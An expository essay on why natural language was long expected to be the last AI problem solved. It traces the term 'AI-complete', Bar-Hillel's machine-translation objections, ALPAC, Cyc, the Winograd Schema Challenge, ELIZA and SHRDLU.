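# Why Natural Language Was Expected to Come Last in AI

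## What does it mean to call language "AI-complete"?

AI researchers have worked on natural language, the languages people speak and write, since the field began in the 1950s. For about seventy years, most of them thought a machine would fully master a natural language only when it reached human-level intelligence, or shortly before. Chess, algebra and medical diagnosis looked like nearer goals.

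Progress came in a different order, through language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the preceding text. After "she poured the tea into the", a good one puts most of its probability on "cup", some on "pot", and almost none on "although". To produce text, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and repeats. Training such a model needs no human labelling, because the correct answer is simply the next word in the text. The training program compares the model's probabilities with that word and adjusts the model to make the word more probable. Pretraining means doing this on a large general body of data, usually text, before adapting the system to particular tasks.

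In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and Google showed that a single pretrained model, after a little further training, could beat specialised systems on a range of language tasks. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions after a few examples in its input. In 2021 models with extra training on program code wrote short working programs, and in November 2022 ChatGPT brought open-ended conversation to the general public. In July 2025 systems that grew out of language models reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Language came early, and engineers built coding, mathematics and software tool use on top of it.

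Researchers who held the older expectation had a word for it. They called language "AI-complete".

### A term from complexity theory

"AI-complete" is a play on "NP-complete", a term from the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much computing they need. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. One example is deciding whether a heap of weights can be split into two groups of equal total. Anyone can check a proposed split by adding up each group, but finding an equal split of hundreds of weights may take a very long search.

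The other idea in the analogy is reduction, a recipe that turns any case of one problem into a case of another, so that solving the new case also solves the old one. The heap problem reduces to the question of whether some group of weights adds up to a given target, with the target set at half the total. Weights of 3, 5, 8 and 10 add up to 26, so the target is 13. The 3 and the 10 reach it, and the 5 and the 8 balance them. A method for hitting targets is therefore also a method for splitting heaps. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has yet found one or proved that none exists.

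By analogy, an AI-complete problem is one whose solution would also solve every other problem in AI. The page on the term at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining it. The usual reference for this is Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a conference paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on computer models of international relations. Erik Mueller had already used the term in March 1987, in a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, on programs that daydream. He wrote that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem because whoever solved any one AI problem could solve the rest.

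The state of AI at the time helps explain why the term caught on. The field's commercial successes were expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow subject. Mallery wrote that they had 300 to 15,000 rules and failed whenever a task went beyond what their programmers had anticipated. He thought the major challenge was moving from these small domains to everyday ones.

By 1991 the term had an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In the 1993 version, a problem is AI-complete if solving it presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". The compilers added that such a problem is "just too hard", and gave two examples: building a system that sees as well as a human, and building one that understands and speaks a natural language as well as a human. They wrote that both problems might look like separate modules, but that every attempt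 so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" it seemed to need. The 1991 version contains the same claim about attempts up to that year.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s that he later revised, Stuart Shapiro called an area AI-complete if solving its problem was equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He argued that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and research had shown that a program needs encyclopedic knowledge to understand ordinary language.

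That conclusion also assumes that a system with all this knowledge could use it, for example to plan or to notice that a plan has gone wrong. Shapiro did not argue for this assumption. He also listed problem solving, reasoning, learning, vision and robotics as AI-complete, without giving language any special rank. Elsewhere in the article he pointed out that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so nobody can have them for a program either. This makes any claim about a "complete" language system hard to test.

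Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to turn the analogy into a theory. He imagined a "Human Oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if a fast algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. He first showed that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in written conversation, is AI-complete, because any AI problem can be written as a question and put to the machine. Question answering also qualifies, because a program that could answer any question, taking the earlier conversation into account, could pass the test. Speech understanding qualifies because text-to-speech software can read the questions aloud. Chess does not qualify, because a chessboard can encode very little information. He classed writing programs to order as "AI-hard", meaning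 at least as difficult as the AI-complete problems but outside the class, because people can ask for programs that no human knows how to write.

This proof depends mostly on its definition of the oracle, which pools the abilities of all human minds. A machine that only has to pass for an ordinary person can decline to prove a theorem, as most people would. So there is still no known way to convert every other AI problem into conversation at that level, as the analogy with NP-completeness requires.

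### Turing on language in 1948 and 1950

The idea is about forty years older than the term. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, in which he asked what a thinking machine with hardly any body could usefully work on. He listed five fields: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He wrote that learning languages would be "the most impressive" because it was the most human of them, but that it seemed to depend too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible.

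*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) made conversation the test of a thinking machine. In it, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. The interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, and can ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In Turing's sample exchange, the witness refuses to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute over a sum, getting it wrong by a hundred. Turing later notes that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, or its accuracy would give it away.

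Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a human. He thought the main difficulty would be writing the program. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it.

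As a shortcut, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he called the child machine, and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. Reward and punishment could do part of the teaching, but alone they carry too little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right. So the teacher also needs a language for giving orders, and Turing thought a symbolic one might work.

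Turing's view of the senses had shifted by then. He thought nobody need worry much that the machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Helen Keller, the American writer who had been deaf and blind since infancy, showed that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other by some means.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with two suggestions for where to begin. Turing wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity, such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them, as people do with a child. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Language was thus a candidate for the first step, provided that the machine could see what the words referred to. Turing did not consider having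 the machine learn from a library of text, and mentioned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* only to illustrate how much storage he had in mind.

### Three claims under one label

People who call language AI-complete can mean at least three different things, and often they do not separate them.

The equivalence claim is that full language understanding and general intelligence each require the other. Shapiro argued for this claim, and the comparison with NP-complete problems fits it best. The order claim is that language ability will arrive after most other abilities. The Jargon File, with its list of failed attempts, is closer to this claim, though according to LessWrong most people use the term only to convey how difficult a problem is. The route claim is that nobody can reach intelligence by starting from language or text. Turing's 1948 worry about sense organs and locomotion leans toward this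 claim.

The term "AI-complete" is loose partly because people confuse two meanings. It can describe a problem that programmers are unlikely to solve before somebody builds a general intelligence, or one whose solution they could readily convert into a general intelligence. Perfect translation plausibly fits the first meaning, but it is hard to see how anyone would turn a perfect translator into a machine that proves theorems. Only the second meaning matches the analogy with NP-completeness, because a solution to an NP-complete problem can be readily converted into a solution to any problem in NP.

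In 2003, in work on computer security, Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined an AI problem as hard if no current program could solve it and the AI community agreed that a solution would be hard to find, as Yampolskiy recounts. Much of the informal case for language also relied on judgments of difficulty. People reasoned that language and general intelligence are both very hard and nobody knows how to do either, so they are probably the same problem. This is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but people can be badly wrong about what is hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was still repeating the suspicion that language understanding is AI-complete in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

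Disproving one of the three claims does not settle the others. Useful, fluent language programs arrived early, which disproves the order claim. A defender of the equivalence claim can still answer that these programs do not yet fully understand language, and that any program that does will be generally intelligent. The analogy with NP-completeness allows this reply, because NP-complete problems have many easy cases and commercial software routinely solves large practical ones, but nobody has a fast method that works on all of them.

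The equivalence claim could also be false on its own. If a program mastered language but remained helpless at everything else, language might still have come last for another reason, such as the amount of vocabulary and custom a speaker has to learn. The route claim could be false while the order claim was true, if text could lead to general intelligence but only with more data and computing than anyone could obtain before robots got there another way. It could also be true while the order claim was false, if fluent programs came early and then improved no further.

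The equivalence claim is in tension with the route claim. If solving language would solve the rest of AI, then language is as good a place to start as any, and Shapiro remarked that researchers in an AI-complete area may see themselves as attacking the whole of AI from one side. And if all the AI-complete problems are solved together, language arrives at the same time as vision and robotics rather than last.

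The argument from equivalence to "language last" also assumes that a program with half of a person's understanding of language is worth very little. The language programs of the 1970s and 1980s made this easy to believe, because they tended to break down on ordinary sentences, usually for lack of some fact about the world that no speaker would bother to mention.

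## Why did understanding a sentence seem to require knowledge of the whole world?

The best-known of these unmentioned facts is that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, used it to argue that machines would never translate as well as people. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired him in 1951 to survey the prospects for translation by computer, the first appointment of its kind according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Bar-Hillel was arguing against colleagues who thought a program could determine a word's meaning from the words around it.

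### Weaver's mask and the 1954 demonstration

In 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent some two hundred acquaintances a memorandum, *Translation*, in which he suggested using the new electronic computers to translate. He asked his readers to imagine looking at a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. Anyone who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means quick or motionless. If the hole also shows N words on either side, then for some large enough N the meaning becomes clear.

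Weaver asked how few words (N) a translator would need to see on either side of an ambiguous word to choose its meaning. In an article on mathematics N might be zero, because mathematicians use nearly every word in a single sense. He called perfect translation "almost surely unattainable" and wanted researchers to find out what error rates they could promise.

Five years later, on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer translating Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. According to Hutchins, the program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, and an operator who knew no Russian fed it more than sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. The program could resolve some ambiguities. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" may belong to the word for coal or the word for angle, and the program chose between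 them by checking the ending.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. He guessed that a hundred rules would cover 20,000 words. A reporter for the *New York Herald Tribune* wrote that the machine would eventually choose the right senses of "taxied" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and then goes home to do housework.

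In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that work on machine translation grew from the equivalent of about three full-time people in 1952, at a cost of roughly ten thousand dollars, to 200 to 250 in 1958, at a cost of about three million dollars.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the same survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) gives the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it. The box was in the pen. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who reads English picks the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

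He granted that Weaver's claim about surrounding words was true of intelligent readers, but thought Weaver was wrong to extend it to computers. Even with the whole story in view, a reader works out the meaning of "pen" by knowing roughly how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are, which isn't on the page. Widening the hole in the mask gives a computer more words but not this knowledge of size.

Bar-Hillel had a second example for colleagues who hoped to use a thesaurus, a list that groups related words. A program that links pens with inkstands would correctly translate "pen" into French as "plume", the writing tool, in "The pen was in the inkstand". It would incorrectly use "plume" in "The inkstand was in the pen" too. The two sentences contain the same words, so a method that considers only which words are nearby cannot distinguish them.

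Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. He could imagine a machine that made the same inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for one that would make them in the same circumstances as a person.

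He did not claim that such sentences were common, and a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, he argued, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified person's would need a human post-editor to correct the machine's output.

Bar-Hillel also distrusted early progress as a guide to how much work remained. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if each word had two on average. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left four with three renderings each, only 81 possibilities would remain. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from this that the job was nearly done. He thought the last 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few per cent would stay out of reach forever.

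### Translation loses its funding

In October 1963 the government agencies funding American research on machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review. The next year the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, appeared in 1966.

ALPAC found that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and it expected none soon. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected versions cost more than ordinary translations and took slightly longer. In tests with physics articles, readers of raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. ALPAC also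 printed recent output next to sentences from 1954 and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Dostert's team had chosen the 1954 sentences, while the later programs were given an article on space biology as it was written.

Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, had written in 1964 that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and would need machines that understood what they were translating. ALPAC quoted him with approval, but its own case was mostly about money. The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, there was no shortage of human translators, and machine translation was not cheaper than theirs. Pierce still recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research on language with computers.

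According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, the committee's findings ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that it was hopeless. Specialists were less sure that it was. A few years later, Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended new funding in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, prepared for the US Air Force with the help of twenty consultants, because they thought good translations were achievable in the near future.

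### Which steps hold

The first half of the argument still holds. People use facts about the world to decide what words mean, and a program with no substitute for those facts will get some sentences wrong. Macklovitch wrote in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996) that everyone in machine translation had come to accept this.

The example of the chairs shows why the point about infinity is weaker than it sounds. A machine could store the number eight and work out the rest, as people do. But it would still have to pick out, from endless possible inferences, the one that matters for the sentence. Macklovitch takes this problem to be the core of the argument, and nobody in 1960 knew how to solve it.

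Bar-Hillel's claim that the machine needs a human post-editor is hard to reconcile with his own standard of quality. In the main survey he compared the machine with an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. A machine could misread an occasional "pen" and still meet that standard if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. So even if the machine will misread some sentences, it doesn't follow that it needs a human editor.

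The most important step in Bar-Hillel's argument for the later history is from missing knowledge to the encyclopedia. He observed that the computer had no information about the size of a playpen, and the only remedy he considered was for people to supply it. He doesn't discuss a program that learns such facts from a large amount of ordinary text. Macklovitch quotes him recalling an earlier hope that computers might use the redundancy of text to make up for their lack of knowledge, but he had given up that hope by 1962.

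It was a natural assumption in 1960, when hardly any text was machine-readable. Bar-Hillel cited an estimate that retyping printed Russian would cost a quarter of a cent per word, at 20 words a minute, and thought it too low. At those rates, retyping a billion words would have cost $2.5 million, most of a year's worldwide spending on machine translation, and taken one typist about 400 working years.

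Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, took a middle position, agreeing that nobody could build a complete store of world knowledge but holding that an incomplete one would still be useful. How useful it could be was a question for experiment, and one such experiment had already been running for more than ten years.

### Cyc, the encyclopedia written by hand

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write the universal encyclopedia after all. He ran the project, called Cyc, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and later at his own company, Cycorp.

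Lenat wanted the facts that printed encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them. His staff took passages from books and newspapers and asked what the writer had taken for granted. If a text says that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened, the reader infers that Wellington was still alive. The staff wrote each missing fact as a statement in a logical language called CycL, so that a program could combine it with others and derive new facts. Some statements contradicted each other, since vampires exist in novels but not in real life. The staff therefore sorted the statements into contexts called "microtheories", each of which only had to be consistent within itself.

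In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that during the 1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and keep learning that way. By 1994 it held about a million statements, and by 2017 about 24.5 million. In a 2025 essay on the project's history, Yuxi Liu put the final total at around 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp sold systems for particular subjects to customers such as hospitals, but Cyc never became able to keep learning on its own by reading.

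It is hard to say how much common sense Cyc had. In a 2015 review of research on commonsense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see it in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions but could ask it only a few of them. In one demonstration, Cyc searched captioned pictures for someone relaxing and returned one of three men in beachwear holding surfboards. The caption did not contain the word "relaxing", so Cyc had made an inference, but only because somebody had already described the picture in the right terms.

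Cycorp also ran into the problem of control. A general theorem prover was too slow on a knowledge base of this size, so the company's engineers wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs, each for one kind of question.

People wrote down tens of millions of facts for Cyc, which is good evidence against Bar-Hillel's view that the number of facts rules out an encyclopedia. Cyc is also the best evidence that writing facts down was a poor way to give a machine common sense. Lenat's first estimate was too low by a factor of about 100 for the number of statements and six for the labour. None of this shows whether a machine could pick up the same knowledge in some other way.

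### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The sentence about the box and the pen is now in so many textbooks that a program could have encountered the answer, so testing for common sense needed better material. It came from another ambiguous sentence. In the early 1970s Terry Winograd, whose program held typed conversations about toy blocks, gave the example of city councilmen who refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if the sentence ends by saying that they advocated revolution, readers take it to mean the women. A translator into French has to choose, because "they" becomes "ils" for the councilmen and "elles" for the women.

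In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of sentences like these. He wanted to replace Turing's imitation game, in which a program can rely on jokes and evasions. Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the design in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase. Both contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the change in wording changes which one it refers to. In one example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. This is Bar-Hillel's problem again, since the reader needs to know that an object must be smaller than the container it fits in.

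The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chooses the first thing mentioned, or the thing people write about more often, will give the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it will get one right and score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The designers also tried to exclude items that word association could settle. They rejected a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" are already associated. People score about 92 per cent on the schemas.

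Programs did badly for some years. A contest in New York in July 2016 offered $25,000 for a program that did as well as people. Its first round used 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from existing texts. Guessing would score 45 per cent, because some pronouns had more than two candidates, and entrants needed 90 per cent to reach the second round. The best entry, by Quan Liu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58 per cent, and the organisers cancelled the second round.

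In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google published *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, which used language models with no database of facts. Their program wrote out both readings of a sentence, one in which the trophy is too big and one in which the suitcase is too big, and chose the reading to which the models gave the higher probability. Fourteen models combined scored 63.7 per cent on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, far below people but above the 52.8 per cent of the best earlier method.

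Scores then rose quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a larger language model of the same general kind. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa learned by filling in words removed from text. Researchers gave both models extra training on pronoun problems before measuring the scores below.

| System | Date | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% |
| Trinh and Le, 14 models | June 2018 | 63.7% |
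| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT with extra training | May 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa with extra training | July 2019 | 90.1% |
| People | | about 92% |

The RoBERTa result came from Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who did not believe that it showed common sense. Their paper, *WinoGrande*, presented a new test of about 44,000 problems, written in pairs by paid contributors. To remove problems whose wording accidentally gave away the answer, they trained many simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of the sentences and threw out the problems that these solved too easily. People scored 94 per cent on the remaining problems, and the best program scored between 59 and 79 per cent, depending on how many of the problems it had trained on. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on the test after seeing only five worked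 examples before each question.

### Did the programs pass, or did the test fail?

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues accepted that programs had beaten the original test by 2019. Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, were co-authors. They did not accept that these programs had human-like common sense. They thought that choosing the referent of a pronoun had turned out to be a poor measure of the wider ability they had hoped to test.

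In 2019, Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge could be answered by association, despite the designers' precautions. Trinh and Le's models scored 83.8 per cent on those 37 and 60.6 per cent on the rest. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring so that a program earned a point only for getting both sentences of a pair right. Under this rule, guessing earns 25 per cent, and a program that ignores the crucial word earns nothing. The language models of the time did no better than chance unless they had trained on similar problems.

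That second result is a serious objection to the 2019 scores, which came from models with exactly that kind of training. It is less clearly an objection to later scores. In 2020, GPT-3 got 88.3 per cent of the original sentences right with no training on the task and no examples. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in the model's training text, but removing the affected items lowered the score only slightly.

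Ine Gevers and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in *WinoWhat* (2025). They reworded every item in WinoGrande's validation set, which researchers use to check models, without changing its meaning. Every language model they tried did worse on the reworded version. They then searched the models' training data for the original items and found that memorisation made very little difference. The models hadn't simply looked up the answers, but their answers depended on wording in a way they shouldn't have if the models were relying on knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

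Both explanations are partly right. The early near-human scores owed a good deal to giveaways and to practice on similar problems, and even the later scores overstate how consistently a model applies what it has learned. But shortcuts don't explain all of the success. Models that nobody had supplied with facts by hand came to interpret most of these sentences correctly, which Bar-Hillel had treated as unimaginable. These included many sentences designed so that nearby words would not give the answer away.

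Every Winograd schema has one right answer, so the test can't show what a program does when a sentence is ambiguous. A person who hears "put it in the pen" with two plausible pens in view would ask which one. In *It Depends* (2025), Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on conversations in which a reference could mean more than one thing. The models tended to settle on one reading or answer for all of them at once instead of asking which was meant. Prompting them to use simpler language made this worse. Further training of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, substantially improved its handling of such cases.

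## What did ELIZA, SHRDLU and other early language programs teach?

In January 1966, the year of ALPAC's report, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. He named it after the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. The program had no universal encyclopedia and no grammar of English. Weizenbaum (1966) explained exactly how it worked, hoping that readers would then stop being impressed by it.

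### One sentence through ELIZA's rules

ELIZA needs a script, a file of rules for one kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions. It lists keywords, some of them ranked. Each keyword has decomposition rules, Weizenbaum's term for patterns that split a sentence into parts. Each decomposition rule has several reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply from those parts.

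One sentence in Weizenbaum's printed dialogue is "My mother takes care of me." ELIZA reads it from left to right and looks up each word in its script. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the script replaces it with "your". "Mother" has no patterns of its own, only a tag that marks it as a family word. "Me" becomes "you". The other words are not in the script, so the text is now "your mother takes care of you". When ELIZA finds several keywords, it uses the one with the highest rank, but here it finds only "my". The first pattern for "my" matches "your" followed at any distance by a family word, and it divides the text into five parts.

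| Part | The pattern asks for | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words, or none | (nothing) |
| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | any words, or none | (nothing) |
| 4 | a family word | mother |
| 5 | any words, or none | takes care of you |

The pattern has four templates, and ELIZA uses them in turn. It used the first, "Tell me more about your family", to answer the patient's previous sentence, which also mentioned a mother. The second is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so ELIZA prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

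The most impressive reply in the dialogue comes at the end, when the patient types only "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the patient's boyfriend "made you come here". The patient had mentioned this near the beginning, and ELIZA had stored a rearranged copy of the sentence to print later, when it found no keyword. If it finds no keyword and has nothing stored, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on".

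Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient describes a boat trip and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a reason. Most of the understanding in the conversation comes from the patient. Weizenbaum wrote that the real test of understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what someone told it, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it read. He also saw that its purpose so far had been to hide its lack of understanding, while a useful system would have to reveal misunderstandings so that people could correct them.

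### What people made of it

Some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists thought the program could grow into an automatic therapist. He concluded that people should not give computers jobs that call for compassion and wisdom, such as a therapist's or a judge's, even if computers could do them.

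It also surprised Weizenbaum that people took ELIZA for a general solution to the problem of understanding language. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) had argued nearly the opposite, that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he had set out to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot.

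For about fifty years nobody saw ELIZA's original code, although copies in other programming languages spread widely. In 2021 Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team typed in the code, wrote replacements for a few missing functions, and got it running on 21 December 2024 on a simulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum wrote it for. With the 1966 script, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the script uses features that this version lacks. The published conversation is therefore close to what the rules produce. The program crashed when someone typed a number, as in "you are 999 today".

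The recovered code also includes a mode for adding rules during a conversation, which Weizenbaum had mentioned only in passing. Lane and colleagues used it to add a greeting rule for "hi", but when they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA printed "Your friends" because "my" outranked "hi". They had to raise the rank of "hi" to get their greeting. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum reported had about fifty keywords, and each new one could interfere with the others in this way.

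### SHRDLU and the blocks

Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, dealt with the lack of knowledge differently, by choosing a subject small enough to cover completely. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) held that a computer has to understand a subject before it can discuss it sensibly, but he thought it would be "folly" to try to give a program everything that people know. His program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated robot arm on a television screen. The user typed commands and questions, and the arm could move blocks and pyramids around a table and put them in a box. Researchers called such a domain a microworld.

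Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explained that SHRDLU has a list of facts about the scene, for example that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. The list is complete for basic properties such as colour and position. A grammar finds the units of a sentence, and other procedures turn those units into small programs, which serve as their meanings. The meaning of "a red cube which supports a pyramid" is a program that finds a block, checks that it is red and has equal sides, finds a pyramid, and checks that the block supports it. If any check fails, the program returns to its last choice and tries another object.

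One of Winograd's examples is the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". It could mean putting a blue pyramid that is on a block into the box, or putting the blue pyramid onto a block that is in the box. The grammar first groups "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single description. Before going any further, SHRDLU searches its list of facts for such an object, because "the" implies that one exists. It finds none, so it goes back and takes "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination.

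SHRDLU now treats the command as a goal and runs a procedure to reach it, which calls other procedures. To grasp an object, the program checks that the arm can move it and whether the hand is already holding it. If the hand is holding something else, SHRDLU finds an empty place and puts that down first. It also moves away anything standing on the object. When the pyramid is on the block, SHRDLU prints "OK". It keeps a record of which goal led to which, so it can answer questions about its reasons. If a user keeps asking "why did you do that?", the program gives the next goal up the chain each time, until it prints "because you asked me to".

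Complete facts also let SHRDLU work out what words such as "it" and "the" refer to. Early in Winograd's dialogue the user types "grasp the pyramid". There are three pyramids, so the program replies that it doesn't understand which one the user means. Three turns later it accepts a question about "the pyramid" because its last answer mentioned one. In "a big red block and a little one", it takes "a little one" to mean a little red block by looking back at the objects already mentioned. ELIZA had no list of things that words could refer to, so it could only copy "it" into its reply like any other word.

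SHRDLU also asked the user to clarify phrases it could not settle, as Weizenbaum had wanted a useful system to do. When the user typed "how many things are on top of green cubes?", it asked whether "on top of" meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. The dialogue illustrates the program's design but is weaker evidence of its reliability. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that the program could answer other questions only some of the time.

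### Why SHRDLU did not grow

Winograd compared SHRDLU favourably with ELIZA, which he thought impressed people because Weizenbaum had restricted the kind of understanding it attempted. Winograd had restricted only SHRDLU's subject, and hoped that its principles would carry over to larger subjects. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a request to the American defence research agency, included plans for stronger problem solving in SHRDLU, programs that understood stories, and computer vision outside the blocks world.

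Extending SHRDLU meant writing more procedures, which depended on one another. The definition of a word was itself a program. "Pick up the big red block" means grasping it and raising the hand, but "pick up all of your toys" means putting them away in the box, so the definition of "pick up" has to check how many objects there are. Someone adding a new kind of object would have to reconsider definitions like this one. Klinger (1975), in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, reported that SHRDLU already used 172 grammatical features, even though its world included no feelings or similes. He also quoted an earlier researcher's warning that in systems of this kind each change affects more and more of the other parts, until the system becomes too awkward for further experiments.

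Winograd illustrated what was missing with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." A listener works out what "it" means from what the speaker is trying to do, so "it" is the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box and the bottle if the speaker has asked for the furniture polish. SHRDLU could do this only in a very limited way, by rejecting some readings on the assumption that people don't ask questions they could answer themselves.

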